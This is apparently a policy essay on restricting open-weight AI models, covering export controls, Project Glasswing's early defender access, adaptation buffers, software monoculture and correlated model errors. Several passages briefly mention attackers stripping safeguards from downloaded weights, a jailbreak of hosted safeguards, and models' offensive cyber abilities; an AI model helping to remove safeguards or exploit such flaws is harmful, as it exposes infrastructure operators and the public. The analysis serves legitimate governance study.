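The January 2025 rule on weights exempted models whose weights were already public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. Restricting publication came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled some American products. Some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and another proposal would have made companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a Lawfare article.

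Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for open and closed models before release. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

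It would be hard to require export licenses for open models without effectively banning them. An article in Just Security argues that to control exports, a developer would have to check who was downloading the model, which would then no longer be open. Testing a model before release avoids this problem because the developer still has the only copy. It is harder to decide what to do if a model passes the test and later turns out to be dangerous.

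Zhou found that by mid-October the United States was responding to distillation with limits on government purchases, technical defences, and support for American alternatives, and had imposed no general ban or new trade restrictions. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' recommendations in November also began with building an American alternative.

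#### China's position

Restricting open-weight models depends heavily on the Chinese government, because most of the capable ones are Chinese (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable and for better safeguards against losing control of it. Some observers took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they misread it and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

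Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, and infers that officials judged the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases bring China prestige and customers, and put pressure on American companies' high prices. Webster does not expect fear of dissidents to change the policy, since the state already monitors its domestic internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change it. The House committees see a more deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, though they also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

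#### What a ban could reach

A US ban could stop American developers from publishing new weights, but another article in Just Security argues that users might switch to Chinese models. Trade restrictions on a foreign developer do not stop it from publishing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 while it was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

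A ban could also cover American websites that distribute the weights, cloud companies that run the models, and businesses that build products on them. Those businesses include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Enforcement would still be difficult. The House committees warn that people can modify and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

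An attacker who already has the weights would have no reason to delete them, and the committees estimate that the attacker could remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A late ban would therefore burden law-abiding people most.

Hardware still limits what some people can do with a model's weights. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, so checks on data-centre customers could catch some misuse after the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Customer checks would do little about models small enough to run on a personal computer.

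### Two precedents: uranium and encryption

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for successful control. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can produce on an industrial scale, so suppliers can sell nuclear fuel to some countries, refuse others and inspect how buyers use it. AI Frontiers calls this an export cartel and points out that it works only if the countries it refuses to supply cannot get the fuel elsewhere. Even with so few producers, control has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military force.

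Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) acknowledges the similarity, noting that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But nuclear inspectors can rely on a fairly sharp line between civil and military programmes, and AI has no such line, since the same chips can train a medical model and a hacking model. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, but not the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

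Encryption is the main precedent for the failure of such restrictions. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software because it feared criminals would use the software to hide from the police. It proposed that products include a back door for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

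Strong encryption was easier to control in earlier decades, when it required expensive machines that only governments and large companies owned. By the 1990s a personal computer was enough, and anyone could send the software across a border. Open-weight models resemble 1990s encryption in both respects, but training frontier models is still more like enriching uranium, because it requires expensive equipment that few organizations own.

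### Why enforcement might have to become more intrusive

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government committed to nonproliferation would have to keep extending its powers. They regard chip controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. But because open-weight models and hosted services are only months behind the frontier, chip controls alone cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce. The government would then have to restrict open weights and even access to hosted models, which would require licences and continuing authority over what companies may release. After that, it might require approval for every new model or limit where AI researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of strong intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

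Restrictions on computation become harder to maintain as algorithms improve. Suppose a government requires a license for every training run above a certain amount of computation, chosen to catch models with some dangerous ability. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for that ability sixfold a year, the government must lower its threshold to 1/36 of the original after two years and 1/216 after three. A rule that might at first cover only a few large companies would later cover universities and start-ups, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

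The record so far supports a weaker version of the argument. The June directive was much more intrusive than a chip control because it made access to a commercial product depend on nationality, but Commerce withdrew it after 18 days. Commerce had already abandoned the rule on weights, and earlier governments had abandoned the encryption controls. A government that finds a control leaking may give it up instead of tightening it. The argument also applies only to a government that wants to keep a fixed capability scarce indefinitely. One that wants a few months' delay can let its restrictions expire.

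### Replies to the escalation argument

Defenders of control argue that the failure of encryption controls does not prove that governments should leave AI alone. Encryption mostly protects people, so the government's failure left the public safer. If the technology had instead made it easier to break into banks and steal state secrets, the same failure would have been a disaster. This is a good argument, but it does not show that control is more feasible, because the software would have been just as easy to copy if it had favoured attackers.

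Another reply is that the great powers share an interest in control. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading because both wanted to prevent it. Similarly, neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have AI that can help make a biological weapon. An agreement between them could also be unusually effective, since their companies build most of the leading models and the Chinese government can stop releases that an American ban could not. But China currently gains from open releases, and Webster sees no sign that China has yet judged any model too dangerous to publish. If the two governments waited for a catastrophe before reaching an agreement, the model's weights would already be public.

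Chips remain a bottleneck at the frontier of AI development. Webster observes that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their customers and train new models at the same time. These companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so by slowing them, chip controls can indirectly delay when a given dangerous capability becomes available to everyone.

AI Frontiers predicts that this advantage will fade, because export controls give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. Chip controls could still be useful under either estimate, but their value would depend on what governments and companies do with the extra time.

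## What a temporary restriction buys

A restriction that lasts only a few months can still reduce harm if people use those months to strengthen whatever attackers would target. Toner's adaptation buffer is based on this idea. The buffer starts when a developer sees a dangerous capability in a frontier model, or has good evidence that one is coming. The developer keeps the model private or lets only selected people use it while companies and governments put defences in place. When access then spreads, through a general release or an open-weight model, attackers find fewer easy targets than they would have at the start.

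The buffer can begin before anyone is able to carry out an attack. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for a research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner thought this forecast was clear enough that the buffer for that capability had already started, and that governments should have been preparing.

She gives two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the capability's wide availability through limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. The other is to forecast specific capabilities better, for example with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A forecast that comes three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a restriction that lasts three months longer, without taking away anyone's access to a model.

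Toner questions whether the buffer will be long enough, both because several threats may arrive at once and because operators of critical infrastructure may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. In an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, she said attackers would move first because a "disaffected teenager in the basement" can use a new model soon after its release, while thousands of American infrastructure operators must work through very old code. She therefore expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually favours defenders. She also thinks the people who run water plants and power grids need well-designed, finished tools more than the most advanced model.

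### A simple model of delay

A small model illustrates how the length of a restriction interacts with the speed of repair. Its values are assumed rather than measured.

Let L be the head start, meaning the number of months defenders spend on repairs before attackers gain the capability. Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the time constant of repair, which is larger when defenders are slower. Suppose that each month defenders fix a steady proportion of the weaknesses that remain. The share still exposed when attackers gain access is then:

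share exposed = e^(−L/τ)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. When the head start equals τ, 37% of the weaknesses remain.

| | 6-month head start | 9-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Fast repair (τ = 6 months) | 37% | 22% |
| Slow repair (τ = 24 months) | 78% | 69% |
| Fast repair, but 20% of weaknesses are unfixable | 49% | 38% |
| Nobody starts until attacks begin | 100% | 100% |

Extending the head start by three months reduces exposure by 15 percentage points when repair is fast, but by only 9 when it is slow. Slow defenders would need a two-year head start to reduce exposure to 37%, but open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within months. Exposure depends only on the ratio of the head start (L) to the repair time (τ), so doubling the speed of repair reduces it as much as doubling the head start.

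Some weaknesses will never get a fix, perhaps because the supplier has closed. If u is the share of such weaknesses, the exposed share becomes u + (1 − u)e^(−L/τ). With u at 20%, even an endless restriction leaves a fifth of the weaknesses open, and the owners have to replace or disconnect those systems.

L includes only the months in which defenders are working. If they start halfway through a six-month restriction, L is 3, and even fast defenders leave 61% exposed. If they wait for the first attacks before starting, L is 0. The restriction still has some value because it postpones the harm, but none of the weaknesses have been fixed when the attacks begin.

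The exposed share is also an imperfect guide to the damage. Developers can fix the worst flaws first, which would reduce the harm faster than the exposed share in the table falls. But attackers look for whatever flaws remain, and one may be enough to get into a network where nine others have been fixed.

### Leaks when one attack is enough

In the model so far, no attacker gets the capability early. Suppose instead that each of 20 potential attackers has an independent 10% chance of getting early access, by stealing weights or opening a fraudulent account. On average, two succeed. For a crime such as ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, this is a good result, because the restriction has kept out 90% of the attackers.

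If a temporary restriction leaves each of 20 attackers with an independent 10% chance of getting early access, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. That is a poor result if a single attack could be catastrophic. To cut the 88% to 10%, the restriction would have to hold each attacker's chance of early access to about 0.5%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If someone posts stolen weights on a public forum, all 20 attackers can get them at once. In the extreme case, where a public leak is the only route to early access and has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 10% chance that all 20 get early access, and otherwise none do. With or without independence, a leaky restriction is much better at reducing the number of ordinary crimes than at preventing one irreversible disaster.

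### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, is the main real-world trial of giving defenders access first. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because it thought no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

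Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Developers had fixed both before the announcement.

Anthropic reported the first results in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and several were finding them more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many software fixes as usual.

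OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.5, putting strict guardrails on the public version and giving vetted defenders a less restricted one through its Trusted Access programme, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports. It also helped federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies enrol. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it again limited the strongest defensive functions to such a programme, according to SC Magazine UK.

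### How much the defenders fixed

Companies that repaired their own code progressed much faster than open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects, and its staff or outside security firms checked many of the findings before reporting them to the projects' maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

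*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public count of reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

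The 12% understates how many of these flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because many reports were recent and some maintainers release patches without announcing them. But most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

Outsiders have been harsher. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic's reason was that publishing a flaw before users have the patch puts them at risk. Software companies usually disclose a flaw 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch.

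VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. The security company took that figure from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard's total on the same date was 629. Even the higher number is small compared with the number of reports. VulnCheck also found that between September and November the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes, while duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. The other finder of a duplicate may already have had the flaw repaired, but a duplicate also means that someone else found the same flaw, and the next person to find it could be an attacker.

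Some of the workload has moved to the maintainers. Anthropic began sending unchecked findings to those who asked for them, and in October it launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Of 34 reports Stenberg had examined, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Even false reports take maintainers' time, though the figure for curl may be unusual, since outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed.

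Nobody can yet say how many attacks the project prevented. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had used only two. VulnCheck sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because developers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking ability in 6 to 18 months. About three weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI found a wider gap in later tests, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and became the first model to complete a second, harder attack.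 Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on tests that mostly measure how well models turn software flaws into working attacks.

The buffer can outlast the release of a rival's hosted model if that model's safeguards work. The same applies to Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, released to the public nine weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon's jailbreak showed that these safeguards were imperfect.

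The lead over open-weight models matters more, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, the lead ended in August, after about four months. Tests by AISI suggest it ended in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The head start therefore lasted roughly four to seven months, plus the few weeks some partners had used the model before April.

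Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in that time, but most of the open-source projects needed longer. The two groups resemble the fast and slow rows of the illustrative table, although no one has measured τ for either.

### The case against delay

A restriction also keeps the model from defenders outside the programme. The first group of Glasswing partners included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Kapoor and Narayanan, like Hendrycks and colleagues, worry most about weak defences in these services. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new partners are from these industries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

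Anthropic's security requirements for each new member slowed the expansion. So did the White House, which urged the company in late April not to broaden access, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cites. On 6 October, about two months after GLM-5.3 became public, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply.

Defenders can use an open-weight model without applying for access. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics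 in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Papadatos's point is strong for hospitals. If a hospital and a ransomware gang get a model on the same day, the gang will probably use it first, so the hospital gains little from early access of its own. It gains more if its software suppliers are in the programme and it installs their patches. Exclusion does more harm when it shuts out a skilled defender and does nothing to slow a capable attacker, such as a state with its own models. Excluded defenders can use weaker models to fill part of the gap. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

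Another objection is that a restriction may remove the urgency to prepare. Once a dangerous model seems to be out of reach, a hospital board or a legislature has less reason to spend money on the problem this year. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic reports that Glasswing prompted many organisations outside it to start checking their own code, so news of a restricted model can work as a warning. But Lambert describes a further increase in people and resources for patching after the wave of serious flaws in October, which suggests that people respond more to visible danger than to a forecast.

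A government could also adopt a restriction and never pay for the defences that would justify it. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments are drawn to restrictions because AI companies bear the burden and the executive can often act alone. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they call the US government's record on it underwhelming. If a technical breakthrough then made such models cheap to train, the lack of preparation would make the damage worse. Glasswing had a smaller version of this imbalance, since the credits for using the model were worth up to 25 times the donations to open-source security groups. Some of the credits paid for writing patches, which maintainers still had to review.

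Kapoor and Narayanan still do not reject short delays, and they call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". They argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for the day they end. Toner would agree, and the illustrative model gives all three some support. With slow repair and a six-month head start, 78% of weaknesses remain. Doubling the speed of repair would reduce that to 61%. A government could get the same result by extending the restriction to a year, but only if no developer anywhere published an equivalent AI model in the meantime.

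## How restricting AI concentrates power and creates single points of failure

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting AI can leave society more fragile even if it keeps dangerous models scarce. They expect restrictions to reduce competition, so that a few companies supply most AI models. Many applications would then run on the same model, making it a single point of failure, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it could exploit all of them. Meanwhile, people who trust the restrictions would neglect other defences, leaving them exposed if someone leaks the weights or an adversary learns to train an equivalent model. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that only a few companies' researchers would be able to study the best models in depth, and that central control over AI concentrates power.

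### Whether restrictions reduce the number of suppliers

AI would be a concentrated industry even without restrictions, because few companies can afford to develop a leading model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. They report that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

How much a restriction concentrates power depends on its design. Requiring a licence to develop models adds fixed costs for lawyers, tests and security, which a large company can spread over many more customers than a start-up can. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that problem because they don't propose licensing developers. But their proposed agreement against publishing the weights of the most capable models could reduce competition even more, because open weights let companies sell AI without paying to train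 it.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that any company with servers can run a published model and sell access to it, so hosts compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. A ban on publication would remove all these sellers. Having many hosts lets customers switch if one host's data centre goes down, but it doesn't protect them from a flaw in the model's weights, which are the same at every host. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes the same point about insurers, which may change vendors and find that the new service uses the same underlying model.

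### The Windows worms

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the danger is Microsoft Windows, which suffered a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, in the 2000s. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to organise a response.

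That September, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) blamed such attacks on software monoculture, the use of the same software almost everywhere. Windows then had about 94% of the US consumer market. Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects a company against random breakdowns, because two machines rarely break at once, but not against a worm, because the spare has the same flaw. Protection against worms requires a different kind of computer. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since each would inherit a monopoly.

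Governments did not impose the cap, and Microsoft dealt with much of the problem centrally. In August 2004 it released a major update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall in almost all configurations, according to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004). Microsoft told eWeek that recovery took 38 days after the Blaster worm of 2003 but only five after Sasser in 2004. In eWeek's *Sasser*, written after a year with little worm activity, the company credits the firewall, automatic updates and greater security awareness. Microsoft was judging its own work, but it could change the default settings for a whole population of computers, which dozens of small suppliers would have struggled to do.

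Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, later qualified its argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Schneier also thought *CyberInsecurity* had understated the drawbacks of diversity. He argued that one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by less skilled staff, and that a second system adds little diversity while giving attackers another way into the network. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought protecting existing systems was more important.

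His argument applies well to hosted AI models. The provider can correct a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas Bengio and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make its users install an update. A few well-defended providers may therefore fix flaws faster than a varied market would. But the provider has to find the flaw and want to fix it, and Microsoft changed its defaults only after several damaging worms.

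### The CrowdStrike outage

A supplier that can fix all its customers' software remotely can also break it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

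Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, and CrowdStrike had strong competitors. The outage did so much damage because many large organisations that run essential services used the same product. A regulator looking only at overall market share would have missed the danger. A more useful measure for AI would be how many hospitals or banks in a region depend on one model, and whether they could work without it for a day.

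CrowdStrike kept its central role but then began releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over when to install them. Staged updates limit how far a mistake can spread, though customers who get them last wait longer for protection against new threats. Providers of hosted models could do something similar by keeping an older version available while customers test a new one.

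The outage shows how dangerous shared dependence can be, but no restriction caused it. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off two models is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor fear, although customers could switch to the company's older models.

### Whether different models fail together

More suppliers make society safer only if their products fail at different times. Suppose one supplier serves the whole economy and has a 5% chance each year of a serious flaw. Now suppose that ten suppliers each serve a tenth of the economy, with the same 5% chance. The expected damage is the same, but the pattern is very different:

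| | One supplier | Ten independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one serious flaw in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that flaws affect at least half the economy | 5% | About 1 in 16,000 |

Diversity replaces a rare disaster with frequent small failures, which is better if society can recover from them. But the 1 in 16,000 figure assumes that the models fail independently. If all ten share the same flaws, the chance of a widespread failure goes back to 5%.

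Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

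Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of this overlap in rejections may be legitimate, since every employer could reasonably reject an applicant who lacks the necessary skills. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) expresses doubt that using one algorithm across an industry makes such exclusion more likely, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think.

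Shared flaws in models are also hard to distinguish from hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the question looks hard and the method misses the monoculture. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether shared flaws or hard questions explained the agreement.

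A later study partly avoids this problem by using weaker open-weight models to measure difficulty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. On one dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Across a larger group of frontier models, allowing for difficulty left the correlation almost unchanged on that dataset and reduced it slightly on another. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

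effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three models and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Under a 50% cap like the one Geer and colleagues proposed, these models would count as three separate products, though on this test they provided little more independent information than one.

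Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of models from 1.9 to 3.8. Open release may therefore add diversity that competition among frontier companies does not. But the added models were less accurate, and a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

Other results vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. Leading models probably share many errors, but not all.

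None of these studies measured security flaws directly. A worm spreads only to computers that share the bug it exploits, and two models that misjudge the same essay can still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. But Bengio and colleagues report that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so models from different companies probably share some security flaws too.

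### Leaks and sudden jumps

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about brittleness is about what happens when a restriction fails. A more successful restriction may leave the secret model further ahead of anything defenders have faced. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a stolen model two years ahead of public ones could handle tasks about 34 times as long.

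Someone who stole a restricted model's weights would escape the provider's monitoring and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. With regular open releases, defenders would face smaller steps in capability, but each step would come earlier, and every attacker would get the model, not only those able to steal it or buy it from a thief.

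A government that uses its restriction as an adaptation buffer can reduce brittleness without publishing anything. Having fewer companies to protect also makes it easier to concentrate money and skilled staff on guarding weights. The brittleness argument is therefore strongest against a government that treats its restriction as permanent.

### Outside research

Researchers can learn much more from a model when they have its weights. Kim and colleagues could test whether shared architecture explained shared errors on a leaderboard of open models because the developers had published the necessary details, but they could not do the same for many proprietary models. A ban on publishing advanced weights would make such work harder just as the models became more important to study.

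Even without a ban, independent researchers cannot afford to retrain a frontier model to check a company's decisions, and companies often have internal models more capable than those they sell. One option Bengio and colleagues list is for companies to give outside auditors full access before release. Auditors could then look for dangerous flaws without the company making the weights public, but the company would still choose who gets access unless a law required otherwise. Open release also lets researchers study questions the company would never have thought to ask.

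### Power in companies and power in the state

A company that controls a widely used model can raise its price, read what customers send or refuse to serve them. A government that controls access can decide which companies may operate and who may use their products. These powers can reinforce each other, because a government can more easily give orders to three companies than to three hundred. They can also limit each other. Anthropic tried to keep its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance, and it could do so only because it controlled them. Antitrust authorities need enough state power to break up or restrain large companies.

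The effects of particular policies differ:

| Policy | Power of leading AI companies | Power of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Raise it, by slowing foreign rivals | Raise it, by letting officials choose buyers |
| Licences for developers | Raise it, if small firms cannot afford to comply | Raise it, especially if officials can refuse for vague reasons |
| Ban on publishing weights | Raises it, by removing cheap competitors | Raises it, because users depend on providers that officials can order to act |
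| Limited release chosen by a company | Raises it | Changes it little, unless officials influence who gets access |
| Liability for harm | May raise it, since large firms can absorb claims | Raises it less than licensing, because courts decide after harm |
| Antitrust enforcement | Lowers it | Raises it somewhat |
| Open release | Lowers it | Lowers control over users, but gives agencies the model too |

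Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the political case for open weights in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model has to trust the company with her requests, which a government can later demand. Hosted services also often require a credit card, which many people under authoritarian governments lack. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she doesn't need a company's permission or have to send it her data. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants activists need.

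The government she opposes has the same freedom. Gladstein describes authoritarian states, particularly China, using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale. An official who wants to identify protesters, or someone planning a coup, can download an open-weight model, and no provider can cut off their access. Open release therefore protects people from losing access to AI, but those who want to control them usually have more computers and better data, and may still end up stronger.

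Some defenders of central control would rather divide authority inside one organisation than spread the technology. Their model is the control of nuclear weapons, where a wide chain of command makes it hard for one person to misuse the arsenal. Such checks could reduce the risk of abuse by a single leader, but they would not help if everyone in the chain obeyed an abusive government, or if the organisation's only AI system had a serious flaw.

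### Competition, open release and several regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor call for competition and open releases in general terms, while the Manhattan Institute makes a specific proposal. American AI companies want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, they would receive it in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

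The bargain takes into account that cooperation on security can also help large companies avoid competing. Its weak point is the evaluation, because evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or someone may later discover a technique that adds one, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats preventing the misuse of such models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders. One country can gain the economic benefits of a release while another suffers the attack. Publishing older models after a delay would reduce the danger while preserving some competition, but it would be less useful to researchers who want to study frontier models.

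Having several regulators, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, can protect against one agency's mistakes or capture by the industry. For example, a financial regulator might notice that too many banks use the same model, even if a national AI agency had approved it. But a company may move to the country with the weakest rules, and a small agency may lack the staff to test a frontier model. Regulators also need independent evidence, because if they all rely on the same company's tests, they may all make the same mistake.

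### Control at the lowest workable level

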